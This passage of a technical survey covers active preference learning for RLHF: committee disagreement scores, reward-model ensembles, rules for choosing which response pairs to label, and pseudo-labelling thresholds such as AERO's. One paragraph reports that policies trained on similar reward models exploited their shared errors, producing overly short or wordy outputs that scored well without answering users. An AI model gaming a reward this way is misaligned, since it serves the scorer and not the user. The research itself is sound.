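A score of zero is ambiguous in another way. Reward models that have learned nothing about a topic may all return 0.5 for every pair in it, and the formula then gives those pairs the same score as real toss-ups. Mutual information detects missing knowledge only if the committee members' predictions differ as a result, which depends on how the developer builds the committee.

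The three formulas can rank pairs differently. If three members give 0.51 and two give 0.49, vote entropy is 0.67, close to the two-response maximum of 0.69, while mutual information is about 0.0002. Vote entropy therefore needs a safeguard against near-ties, and Singhal and colleagues discard pairs on which the members' average entropy exceeds 0.6, which for a single member means a probability between 0.29 and 0.71. Variance and mutual information differ mainly near certainty. Two members at 0.55 and 0.45 have the same variance as two at 0.99 and 0.89, but the second pair has about five times the mutual information, because one member gives B eleven times the probability that the other does.

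Disagreement should be measured between predicted probabilities rather than raw rewards, because raw rewards can differ even when the predictions are the same. One reward model may give two responses rewards of 3 and 2 while another gives them 103 and 102, yet both predict a 0.73 probability that the first response is preferred.

Variance and mutual information are calculated for pairs of responses, so a developer who wants to rank prompts can take the highest or average value over several pairs. Sixteen responses make 120 pairs, but each reward model has to score only the sixteen responses, and the values for all the pairs can be calculated from those scores. Vote entropy over many responses gives one number per prompt directly, but two paraphrases of the best answer can split the vote and make the models seem to disagree about a prompt when they actually prefer the same answer.

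### Building a committee

The most direct method is to train the same reward model several times, which produces a deep ensemble. The copies start from different random weights, at least in the final layer, and often train on different random subsets of the labels. Memory use grows with the number of copies. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) estimates that ten separate reward models based on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma need roughly 90 GB.

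A committee of reward models needs far less memory and compute if its members share a backbone, a single language model that turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers called features. Each member is then a small output network, called a head, that turns those features into a reward. The backbone runs only once per response for the whole committee. In the same work, ten heads on one Gemma backbone took 9.34 GB, with only 20,480 parameters to train. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, lists other ways to save memory or compute, such as training a small set of added weights for each member or randomly switching off parts of one network to imitate a committee.

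Very simple heads may disagree for reasons unrelated to where labels are needed. If a head computes a weighted sum of fixed features, its loss has a single minimum once there are enough labels. Heads trained for long enough on the same labels therefore reach the same weights, and any remaining disagreement reflects their starting weights and when training stopped. Singhal and colleagues add a penalty that pulls each head towards its own random starting weights, which keeps the heads different where the labels don't constrain them.

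An epistemic neural network is a more deliberate solution. It takes an index as input along with the prompt and response, and each value of the index selects one plausible reward function. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses one with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma backbone, 100 committee members and an ordinary head that gives the best single estimate. Each member sums the outputs of two small networks, a prior network with fixed random weights and a trained head. New labels first update the backbone and the ordinary head. The members' heads then train on the same labels while the backbone stays fixed. All this adds well under 5% to the parameter count.

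The fixed random networks make the members differ where labels are missing, so an untrained committee of this kind does not return 0.5 for every pair. Suppose the labels on a familiar kind of pair imply a reward difference of 2. If one member's prior network contributes 0.7 and another's contributes −0.4, their trained heads learn to supply 1.3 and 2.4, and both members arrive at 2. On an unfamiliar kind of pair, the heads have had no labels to learn the correction from, so the random contributions remain and the members disagree.

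However, the prior networks take only the backbone's features as input. If the backbone gives nearly the same features to a response with the correct dosage and one with a wrong dosage, every member gives the two responses nearly the same reward, and the committee predicts that each is about equally likely to be preferred, even if more heads are added.

### Shared pretraining and shared mistakes

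Separately trained members can have a similar problem, because developers usually start them all from the same pretrained language model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much this matters. They pretrained five versions of Google's T5 model from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then trained five reward models from each version, giving 25 for each task and size.

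On test data resembling the training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. For summaries of Reddit posts, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of many sampled responses and the others scored its choice. Reward models from the same pretraining run as the one that picked the response rated it more highly than those from other runs, and the gap remained with larger models. Two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, both on summaries and on assistant dialogue.

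A committee of reward models from one pretraining run would therefore miss some disagreements that a more varied committee would show. Selecting extreme responses, as best-of-many sampling does, also makes those disagreements more common. During reinforcement learning, the reward models' rankings of the policy's responses also became less alike, especially between models from different pretraining runs. A committee that agreed at the start of training may disagree more later, so the developer should recompute the disagreement scores on the current policy's responses.

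Reward models with different pretraining seeds still shared some mistakes because they learned from the same labels and the same kind of text. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies with their committees and found that the policies exploited errors common to all members. Summaries became too short when the policy was rewarded for factual accuracy and too wordy when it was rewarded for overall quality. In one dialogue example, reward models that were too similar all gave a good score to a long reply that did not answer the user. Committee disagreement is low on such a response even though the scores are wrong.

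Few developers can afford to pretrain five models for a committee. Starting each member from a base model published by a different organisation would be cheaper, but the T5 experiment did not test this, and those models may have been trained on much of the same text.

### Early tests against random selection

The case for committees in preference learning began with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players from comparisons between video clips one or two seconds long. They used a committee of three reward models, each trained on a random resample of the labels. They generated ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and kept those on which the models' predictions varied most.

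*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) interprets this score as the variance of the members' votes, q(1 − q), where q is the share that prefers the first clip. With three members, this variance can only be 0 or 2/9, so on this reading the rule separated unanimous pairs from split ones but could not rank pairs within either group.

Christiano and colleagues compared the rule with random selection, using the same number of labels for both: 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. The labels came from the tasks' true reward functions. Selection by disagreement helped on some tasks, but on others "it actually impairs performance". Some of the differences may be noise, because they averaged only five runs for the robot tasks and three for Atari. They described the score as a crude approximation and said the expected value of the information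 in a label would be a better criterion.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) counted those earlier results as a gain in about three quarters of the tasks, and they applied the method to text and real human labels. They used an existing collection of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and hid each label until a rule selected that comparison. At each step, the rule chose one of 16 random comparisons, up to a total of 4,096 selected. They started each committee member as a copy of the same 417-million-parameter language model with a new random final layer, then trained all of its parameters on its own random half of the selected comparisons.

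In tests over five seeds, none of three alternatives was significantly more accurate than random choice. The first picked the comparison whose average prediction was closest to 0.5, the second picked the one with the highest variance between ensemble members, and the third drew one member at random and followed its highest predicted reward. The result was the same with 1,024 labels and on summaries of news articles, a kind of text absent from training.

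In a second experiment, Gleave and Irving tested the uncertainty estimates directly. They trained a model on all the human labels and treated its probabilities as the truth, so they knew exactly how noisy each simulated label was. They then trained committees on part of the data and checked whether the members disagreed most where their average prediction was furthest from the truth. The rank correlation was about 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, where 1 would be perfect and 0 useless. For bell-shaped quantities, if a score correlates at 0.36 with the error, the top-scoring item of 16 has an error only about a third as far above average, in expectation, as the item a perfect score would pick. Disagreement was this weak a guide even though the averaged predictions were well calibrated, with summaries given a 70% chance of winning doing so about 70% of the time.

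Gleave and Irving suspected that shared pretraining had left the committee members too similar, and the later T5 experiment makes this more plausible. The task may also have left little room for improvement. Even when trained on the full collection, their 417-million-parameter model matched only 62% of the human labels, so the rules could differ only within a narrow range above the 50% expected by chance. The negative result is strong evidence against using that committee on that task, but weaker evidence against committees in general.

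### Redundant prompts in a batch

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) studied the same summaries in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* and gave a different explanation. Labellers work in batches, so a selection rule has to choose hundreds of prompts before any new label can change its scores. If the reward models disagree about one kind of prompt, all the prompts of that kind score highly, and the batch fills with near-copies.

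The divided committee in the table shows how much this overstates the value of a batch. Its pair scores 0.40 nats before labelling but only 0.17 after one label, because that label removes much of the uncertainty. Ten copies of the pair in one batch would have a combined score of about 4 nats, though five equally likely members have only 1.61 nats of uncertainty to remove. Scoring each batch by its joint information would avoid this double counting, but the number of possible batches makes that impractical.

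Melo and colleagues ran a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model over the data once, stored its features and trained a committee of small networks on them. Starting from 320 labelled comparisons, they selected 320 more in each of 75 rounds, retraining the committee each time. They measured the average log-probability that the committee gave to held-out human labels, which rewards accurate confidence as well as correct predictions.

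Mutual information alone did no better than random selection on the Reddit posts, but it did beat random selection on news articles. Only about 70% of the prompts in each batch it selected were distinct, and some posts appeared ten or more times in the first batch. This duplication explains the poor Reddit result better than it explains Gleave and Irving's failure in 2022, because they chose each comparison from a fresh random draw of 16, which makes runs of duplicates much less likely.

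Their remedy, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen:

score = MI + β [ ln D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1) / d ]

D(x) is twice the distance, in the language model's features, from prompt x to its 13th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, so it is large for an unusual prompt. n(x) counts the already selected prompts within half of D(x), and ψ is the digamma function, which grows much like a logarithm. The developer sets β and d, and Melo and colleagues used 0.01 and 1. After selecting each prompt, the program updates only the counts, so the next choice in the same batch avoids the area just covered without retraining.

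With those settings, the first selected neighbour lowers a prompt's score by 0.01 and ten neighbours lower it by 0.029. Such small penalties matter only when committee scores are close together, so a developer with a more divided committee may need a larger β. Melo and colleagues found that values about ten times too high or too low still worked well. The bonus had less influence in later rounds, as the selection covered more of the pool.

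With five seeds, BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to reach the same quality on Reddit posts, and 68% fewer on news articles. With about 24,000 labels, it matched a committee trained on all 92,858. The saving on Reddit stayed between 31% and 33% when models of 70 and 140 billion parameters replaced the 7-billion-parameter model. Mutual information alone still gave no benefit with these larger models, so increasing model size did not remove the redundancy.

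Removing either the committee term or the diversity bonus made the results worse. Replacing mutual information with the entropy of the average prediction made them much worse, even with the bonus in place. This supports subtracting the committee members' own entropy when the labels come from people. Melo and colleagues note that labellers in this kind of work typically agree only 60% to 75% of the time, so a rule based on total uncertainty would use much of the labelling budget on comparisons on which people are split.

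The 33% saving may not carry over to other pools of prompts. This one contained about 14,000 distinct prompts for more than 92,000 comparisons, so random selection wasted labels on repeated prompts. BAL-PM would have less to improve if a developer started with one pair for each distinct prompt. The experiment also trained only a preference model, not a policy. The bonus is larger for unusual prompts, including nonsensical ones if the language model spreads them widely across its features, so a developer should filter out nonsense before scoring.

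### Recent tests of committee quality

By 2026, researchers were testing the uncertainty estimates themselves. *RewardUQ* compares committees of small heads with other methods and measures how often each is right when it is confident. Each model gives a response a range of plausible rewards, which for a committee is the average plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The model is considered confident about a pair of responses if their ranges do not overlap. The share of pairs on which it is both confident and wrong matters most to a developer who skips labeling prompts where the reward models agree, because no label would correct those errors.

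The size of the base model and its earlier training had the largest effects on the results. Most earlier work had started from general pretrained models, but *RewardUQ* recommends starting from a model already tuned as a reward model. Gleave and Irving started from general models, as did Melo and colleagues, so better starting points might have improved both groups' committees. However, committee members that start from the same tuned reward model inherit its preferences as well as its knowledge, and may share more of its mistakes.

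*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Bıyık, 2026) compared scoring formulas on 12 simulated control tasks. It tested each formula with five ways of representing uncertainty, including a five-member deep ensemble, using 60 simulated labels and 12 random seeds for each. Mutual information was the only score with which all five methods did at least as well as random selection. With vote disagreement or total entropy, at least one method did worse. The models were small networks trained on robot movements, so the result is stronger evidence for mutual information than for committees of language models. None of the five methods accurately predicted labels from a crowd of people with differing preferences.

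The most direct recent evidence for language models is the random control in *AERO*. Prompts chosen by vote entropy beat an equal share chosen at random, though the labeller was simulated. The two tests on real human labels used the same collection of summaries. One found no benefit from committee disagreement. In the other, committee disagreement alone helped on news articles, but on Reddit posts it helped only after Melo and colleagues added prompt diversity. A developer who tries a committee should therefore use mutual information, guard against duplicates, and still compare the results with random selection.

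Developers can check a committee of reward models before using it to choose prompts by comparing its predictions with existing human labels on a few hundred random pairs. When every member gives one response about a 0.95 probability of being preferred, labellers should prefer that response about 95% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, the members are all overconfident, and their agreement is a poor reason to skip a prompt. Pairs on which the members disagree are harder to judge this way, because a high error rate there may come from disagreement among labellers. To find out whether labels for those pairs were worth collecting, developers have to train on them and compare the result with training on labels for random pairs.

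## Choosing the two responses to compare

A well-chosen prompt can still produce a useless label if the labeller sees two equivalent responses. Suppose a policy answers a question sixteen times, giving one date twelve times and another date four times. Of the 120 possible pairs, 72 give the same date, so 60% of the time a random pair leaves the labeller only the wording to judge. Researchers agree that near-duplicates waste labels, but they disagree about whether the best pairs are close in quality or far apart.

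### Five rules applied to one prompt

Suppose a committee of three reward models gives these rewards to five responses to the same prompt.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 3.0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| W | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| X | −3.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Y | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Z | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 | −2.2 |

Random selection makes all ten pairs equally likely, including the three that contain only poor responses. It needs only two responses per prompt and no committee.

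Double Thompson sampling draws a committee member at random and takes the response it ranks first, then keeps drawing until it finds a member that ranks a different response first. Members 1 and 3 rank V first and member 2 ranks W first, so the labeller compares V with W. Only responses that some member ranks first can be chosen, which concentrates the labels on the leading candidates.

The greatest-variance rule, often called infomax, picks the pair on which the members' preference probabilities vary most. For X against Y, those probabilities are 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95, with a variance of 0.081. For V against W the variance is 0.058, so the labeller sees X and Y. Their answer would help show which member is right, but both responses are poor on average.

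A near-tie rule picks the pair with the smallest gap in average reward, here Y and Z. All three members predict a 55% chance that Y will win, so the label would not help determine which member is right. A large-gap rule picks V and Z. Every member predicts at least a 97% chance that V will win, so the label will probably match their predictions, but the pair gives a policy a clear example of what to do and what to avoid.

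### Fewer labels with the greatest-variance rule

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) compared several of these rules. They used 100 responses per prompt from Google's small Gemini Nano model, a ten-member committee and a simulated labeller built on the larger Gemini Pro. They trained no policy, and instead tested each learned reward model by having it pick the best of 100 new responses. Double Thompson sampling did best, matching the quality that random pairs reached with 30,000 labels while using about a tenth as many. The greatest-variance rule did very well at first but later fell far behind. They suggested that it kept collecting information that didn't help find the best response, as with X and Y above.

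Several of the same researchers at Google DeepMind nevertheless used the greatest-variance rule in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (March 2026), this time while training a policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Asghari and colleagues used 200,000 different prompts in random order, covering writing, coding, mathematics, summarization and other tasks. Each round had five steps:

1. Take the next 64 prompts.
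2. Sample sixteen responses to each from the current policy.
3. Have the 100 committee heads predict the preference for all 120 pairs, and select the pair with the greatest variance.
4. Get one label for that pair from a simulated labeller, a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It draws the label at random from its Bradley-Terry probabilities.
5. Update the reward model and then the policy.

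With fewer than 20,000 labels, this procedure performed as well as offline training with 200,000 labels. Performance was measured by how often the simulated labeller, which also supplied the training labels, would prefer the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, averaged over 1,000 new prompts.

In one of their examples, the prompt asks whether a remark about getting water from vegetables expresses positive or negative sentiment. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which give the same answer, so no labeller could usefully choose between them. The pair with the most variance was "positive" and "Neutral.", which give different answers for the labeller to choose between.

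These pairs came from the committee before it was trained on any labels, when its members were still random networks, so the rule was mostly detecting that two responses differed. A simpler method might achieve some of the same effect. *REAL* (2024) selected responses with dissimilar embeddings and found that such pairs trained policies better under DPO, while very similar pairs were more prone to label noise. Choosing the least similar pair would therefore be a useful control when testing a committee.

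### Where the tenfold saving came from

The offline run differed from the full method in more than its choice of pairs. It collected every label on the starting policy's responses, trained a reward model once, and then trained the policy. Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions. One retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels, each time collecting new labels on the latest policy's responses. The other updated both models after every 64 labels but sent the labeller two responses picked at random from the sixteen.

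That last version is the random control for pair selection. The Salt's newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* notes that both intermediate versions helped but did not close the gap. Pair selection therefore accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, and updating the models during collection accounts for the rest.

Frequent updating worked only when Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal used to train the policy. Without the nudge, the algorithm raises or lowers a response's probability in proportion to p − 1/2, where p is the reward model's estimated probability that the response beats another one. If p is 0.8, the response gets a signal of +0.3 and the other gets −0.3. A nudge of 0.05 changes these to +0.35 and −0.25. Policies trained without the nudge improved for a while and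 then deteriorated sharply. Lowering the learning rate or going back to an earlier version of the policy gave worse results than the nudge.

The widely quoted 1,000-fold saving is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to each method's win rates,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b),

where n is the number of labels and a and b are fitted constants. Extending the curves, they projected that a million labels with their method would match a billion with offline training. A billion is 5,000 times the number of prompts they had, and small errors in b matter a great deal over that distance. With b = 0.10, such a curve reaches a 75% win rate at 1,024 times a labels. With b = 0.12, it needs only about 320 times a.

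The method chooses which responses to compare, but not which prompts to label. It takes prompts in random order and requests one label for each. Asghari and colleagues leave prompt selection to later work. Their result supports using a committee to pick pairs, but provides no evidence that a developer can safely skip prompts on which the committee agrees.

### The case for near ties

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a simple observation about confidence intervals. Suppose a reward model estimates that one response is better by 3, give or take 2. The interval is wide but lies entirely above zero, so the order is already settled. If the estimate is 0.2, give or take 0.5, the interval is narrow but includes zero, and the better response is still unknown. Rules that look only at uncertainty would label the first pair. Zhao and Jun would label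 the second, using the score

half-width of the interval − |estimated gap|.

The scores for the two pairs are −1 and 0.3. If the half-width is the committee's standard deviation, Y and Z in the earlier table score −0.2, because every member gives them nearly equal rewards. X and Y score highest, at 0.63, just ahead of V and W at 0.58. Zhao and Jun's rule therefore favours small gaps only where the reward model is also uncertain about them.

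They prove that this can save many labels when a few pairs are much closer than the rest. Suppose that, of 100 unrelated pairs, 99 have a gap of 1 and one has a gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, ordering every pair correctly takes about 10,000 labels if they are spread evenly across the pairs, and about 200 with their rule.

In their main test, they trained a simple reward model on frozen features from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using human labels from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Each prompt already came with two responses, so the rule chose prompts and pairs together, 50 at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out labels more accurately than those trained on pairs chosen at random or by four other rules. They also picked better responses from sets of eight, as scored by two other reward models,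 though some of the differences were within the noise.

Choosing the pair with the smallest estimated gap, without considering uncertainty, worked less well. In the human-label test, this rule lagged early but later caught up. On synthetic data, it used its labels on a group of similar pairs whose responses were closely matched, left many easier pairs uncertain, and did much worse than every other rule.

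Zhao and Jun's goal may also overstate the practical value of near ties, because it counts every misordered pair equally, even though choosing a response that is worse by 0.1 makes very little difference to a user. At that gap, a labeller prefers the better response only 52.5% of the time, so it takes hundreds of labels to establish the order. People often decline to choose in such cases. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11% when people compared responses from two models, rising to 21% when the two models were almost evenly matched overall. Zhao and Jun leave open how much a more accurate reward model improves the policy trained on it.

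### The case for moderate gaps

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, argue that a good comparison should be neither obvious nor empty. They liken an obvious one to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. Their measure is Fisher information, which determines how precisely labels can pin down the reward model's weights. If a reward is a weighted sum of features, each pair contributes

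(difference in features)² × p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the first response wins. With many features, the squared term becomes a matrix. The second factor is largest at a tie, but the first is close to zero for responses as similar as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

When the reward depends on one feature with a weight of 1, the best gap is 2.4. A pair with this gap contributes 0.44, compared with 0.06 for a gap of 0.5 and 0.17 for a gap of 5. At this gap, the labeller prefers the better response about 92% of the time, so even a fairly predictable label can be the most informative. With many features, two responses can differ greatly and still have equal rewards, so the best gap depends on the pair.

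Shen and colleagues recommend a classical rule called D-optimality, which chooses a batch of pairs to maximise the determinant of the combined information matrix. The determinant is larger when the pairs differ in many ways, so the rule also discourages redundant batches. They tested it against random selection, near ties, large gaps and other rules, using responses from three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and labels from an existing reward model. In each round, they selected from 22,500 pairs drawn from 500 prompts. D-optimality and a version that accounted for earlier labels gave the most accurate rankings and the best picks from sets of 500 responses. Results from the other rules were less stable across five seeds.

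These findings are closer to Zhao and Jun's than the difference in emphasis suggests. Both sets of experiments measured reward models, and in both, a rule that used only the estimated gap did worse than one that also took into account what the reward model had yet to learn. Zhao and Jun's rule also beat D-optimality, though by less than it beat some others. D-optimality did well early in their test but improved little later.

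### The case for large gaps

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion in *ActiveUltraFeedback* when they tested policies as well as reward models. For about 60,000 prompts, they collected responses from 30 open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the response with the higher average in each pair became the preferred one.

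Two proposed methods look for pairs of responses with a large gap in reward. Double reversed Thompson sampling compares the response that one committee member scores highest with the response that another randomly drawn member scores lowest. DeltaUCB estimates a range of plausible rewards for each response and picks the pair with the largest gap between the top of one range and the bottom of the other. The table compares these methods with other selection rules, showing the average scores of the preferred and rejected responses, the gain in percentage points from DPO averaged over four benchmarks, and the gain on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench 2.

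| Rule | Preferred | Rejected | Policy gain | Reward-model gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 4.52 | 3.56 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty | 3.67 | 3.16 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.86 | 4.58 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 4.75 | 1.97 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.71 | 2.11 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Large Qwen model against small one | 4.55 | 2.92 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

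Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.8 points for policies and 2 points for reward models as significant. For policies, both large-gap rules beat random pairs by far more than 0.8 points. Policies also did better with 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs than with 60,000 random ones. Much of the improvement came from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but without it double reversed Thompson sampling still gains 8.3 points on average, compared with 3.6 for random pairs.

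Double Thompson sampling, the winner in 2024, now did worse than random selection on both measures. It found excellent responses but paired them with others almost as good, which left DPO little contrast to learn from. The greatest-uncertainty rule favored small, older models, because their erratic quality made the committee most uncertain about them, so even the preferred responses averaged only 3.67. The 2026 DeepMind experiment could not have this problem because all sixteen responses came from the policy being trained.

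The method in the last row used no labels. Melikidze and colleagues paired responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 0.6-billion-parameter one, and assumed that the larger model's response was better. This produced the best DPO policy but by far the worst reward model. The advantage for policies also disappeared under two alternatives to DPO, where the large-gap rules remained among the best.

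### Does it matter what the labels are for?

The conflict might arise because reward models and policies need different pairs. A reward model has to rank responses, so it needs labels on pairs whose ranking is uncertain. A policy trained with DPO needs a good response to imitate and a clearly worse one to avoid. Asghari and colleagues' algorithm selects pairs differently for each purpose. It collects labels on the pairs with the greatest variance, but three quarters of the pairs used to train the policy contrast high- and low-scoring responses, with the reward model supplying the preference.

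Some of the results from Melikidze and colleagues fit this explanation. Choosing the most uncertain pairs improved the policy only about a third as much as choosing random pairs, while the reward model did at least as well as it did with random pairs. Pairing the two Qwen models helped the policy and hurt the reward model. But the large-gap rules also produced the best reward models, which the explanation does not predict.

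Qi and colleagues provide a second counterexample, since their small-gap pairs helped train reward models as well as policies. Belakaria, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Sharpe Ratio-Guided Active Learning for Preference Optimization in RLHF*, also improved policies with a rule that favours near ties. They scored each pair by taking the size of the DPO update under each possible label and dividing the average by the standard deviation. If the policy gives the first response a probability p of winning, the two sizes are in the ratio 1 − p to p. Treating both labels as equally likely makes the score 1/|1 − 2p|, which is highest when p is near 0.5. Their method raised win rates by up to 5% over the baseline while using less than 18% of the available pairs.

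These two studies measured the gap in the policy's implicit reward, whereas Melikidze and colleagues used the gap predicted by a separate reward model. A pair can have a small gap on one measure and a large gap on the other. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) selected 40% of a set of labelled pairs by large reward-model gap, by small policy gap, or by a score combining the two. The combined score gave the best policies with both a Llama and a Gemma model. A pair seems most useful for training when one response is much better and the policy has not yet learned to favour it. However, *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that DPO converges faster when the policy's own probabilities also favour the better response by a wide margin.

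The source of the responses also matters. When Melikidze and colleagues drew responses from only the fifteen largest models, the policy improved much less, whereas the five largest and five smallest together did nearly as well as all thirty. Samples from a single policy vary less in quality, but pairing responses with a large reward gap can still help. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) drew 200 responses per prompt and found that DPO usually worked best when one response was about two standard deviations above the average reward and the other about two below, which beat pairing the very best with the very worst. If rewards are normally distributed, the best and worst of sixteen samples are on average only about 1.8 standard deviations from the mean, so a developer with that many samples can simply pair those two.

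If all the samples give the same wrong answer, none of these rules can produce a useful pair, but a developer can take the second response from a different model.

If a developer trains a separate reward model, the evidence favours collecting human labels for pairs about which the committee is uncertain, after removing near-duplicates and pairs in which both responses are poor. The developer can then use the reward model to pick pairs with a large quality gap for training the policy. For DPO without a reward model, the evidence is stronger for using pairs with a large quality gap, but human labels may add little for these pairs. If the developer already expects V to beat Z 99% of the time, a model could label that pair and a person could compare V with W instead.

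## Deciding which prompts go without a human label

Once every prompt has an acquisition score, the developer has to set the threshold above which a person labels the prompt and decide what to do with the rest. The developer can either drop those prompts or train on a model's choice of the better response, called a pseudo-label. Dropped prompts have no effect on the policy, but pseudo-labels reinforce the model's existing judgments, including any that are wrong.

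### Where to draw the line

A fixed threshold sends every prompt with a disagreement score above a chosen value to the labellers. It applies the same standard to every batch, but the number of labels varies, and the developer has to reset it whenever the temperature, sample count or committee changes. As the models become more confident, fewer prompts pass the threshold, which saves labels but hides mistakes if the confidence isn't justified.

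Sending a fixed share of each batch for human labeling, such as the 20% of prompts with the most disagreement, makes the cost predictable, which suits a contract with weekly deliveries. However, a batch with hardly any disagreement gets as many labels as one with a lot.

A per-batch threshold adapts to each batch. Otsu's method, which comes from image processing, sorts the scores, tries every possible cut, and keeps the one that maximises

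w₀ w₁ (u₀ − u₁)²,

where w₀ and w₁ are the shares of prompts below and above the cut and u₀ and u₁ are their average scores. Suppose eight prompts score 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1. Cutting just above 0.4 gives groups that average 0.12 and 0.93, and a value of 0.155. Cutting just below 0.4 gives 0.141, and the other cuts give less, so the last three prompts go to the labeller. The method uses only the relative spacing of the scores. If all eight were ten times smaller, it would send the same three prompts, even though the committee now agreed about nearly everything.

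None of these rules accounts for how often the model is wrong on the prompts that go without a human label. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026), which deals with reasoning problems, measures this before setting its thresholds. It ranks the problems by uncertainty, obtains correct answers for 100 of them spaced evenly along the ranking, and calculates the model's average accuracy over a sliding window of 20. It sets the labelling threshold where that average first falls below 30%.

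A developer could do the same with preference labels by checking how often people agree with the committee at each level of disagreement. But each test pair would give only one yes-or-no result, so if the true agreement rate were 80%, the rate measured in a window of 20 pairs could easily fall anywhere from 62% to 98%. A usable estimate would need several hundred labels.

### AERO, step by step

The committee method that Singhal and colleagues call AERO combines a per-batch threshold with pseudo-labels. Each round works as follows:

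1. Take 128 prompts and sample twenty responses to each from the current policy, at temperature 0.7.
2. Have each of twenty reward models, which share a backbone, vote for its favourite response, and compute each prompt's vote entropy.
3. Split the 128 scores with Otsu's method.
4. For a prompt above the threshold, draw one reward model at random and take its favourite response. Pair it with the response for which the committee's estimates of the difference in reward vary most, and send the pair to the labeller.
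5. For a prompt below the threshold, search all 190 possible pairs for the one on which the committee's average prediction is furthest from 0.5. That prediction supplies the pseudo-label.
6. Train the reward models on the labeller's labels only. Train the policy on both kinds of label, using DPO.

In steps 4 and 5, an ambiguity filter first removes near-ties, the pairs on which the committee members' average entropy exceeds 0.6. If no pairs remain, the prompt is dropped. During the first eight rounds, the labeller judges all 1,024 prompts because an untrained committee's votes mean little.

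The restriction in step 6 keeps the reward models from reinforcing their own predictions. Suppose a reward model gives response A an 80% chance of winning, and people prefer A 80% of the time. By the slope argument in the first section, human labels push the estimate up by 0.2 in four cases out of five and down by 0.8 in the fifth, so the pushes cancel. A pseudo-label always favours A, so it pushes the estimate up by 0.2 every time. The reward model would become more certain without learning anything, and its prompts would seem less and less in need of human labels.

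### How many labels AERO saved

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other methods that train on fresh responses. Online DPO gets a label for a random pair of responses to every prompt. COPO, which they adapted to this setting, also gets a label for every prompt, and gives the policy a bonus for trying unfamiliar responses. SEA, from 2024, chooses pairs with the same kind of committee as AERO, but gets labels for about 70% of prompts without regard to disagreement. The table gives each policy's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, with the number of labels in brackets.

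| Model | Before training | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10.1 | 12.9 (64,000) | 12.5 ± 0.4 (64,000) | 14.2 ± 0.2 (45,300) | 15.3 ± 0.4 (31,500) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8.1 | 8.8 (64,000) | 11.1 ± 0.5 (64,000) | 11.5 ± 0.5 (45,300) | 11.7 ± 0.4 (27,300) |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.7 | 40.5 (38,400) | 38.9 (38,400) | 44.4 (27,300) | 44.4 (18,300) |

AERO used 51% to 57% fewer labels than online DPO or COPO and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA. Its win rate was clearly higher than SEA's on Qwen and about equal on the two Llama models. The figures with standard errors are averages over three seeds. The rest, including all results at 8 billion parameters, come from single runs. On a second benchmark, Arena-Hard, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 17.0 before any training, 17.2 after AERO and 17.7 after online DPO. These differences are within the margin of error.

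The random control is better evidence that disagreement itself helped. Singhal and colleagues sent the same average share of prompts to the labeller but chose them at random, and kept the rest of the method the same. On Llama-3.2-1B, AERO's average win rate was higher than the control's at every number of labels that both reached, and AERO did better overall in all three paired runs. The simulated labeller was noiseless, so the control doesn't show whether the advantage would hold with human labels. Removing the ambiguity filter made little difference, but a test with a noiseless labeller probably understates the filter's value, because the filter is meant to avoid pairs on which people would disagree.

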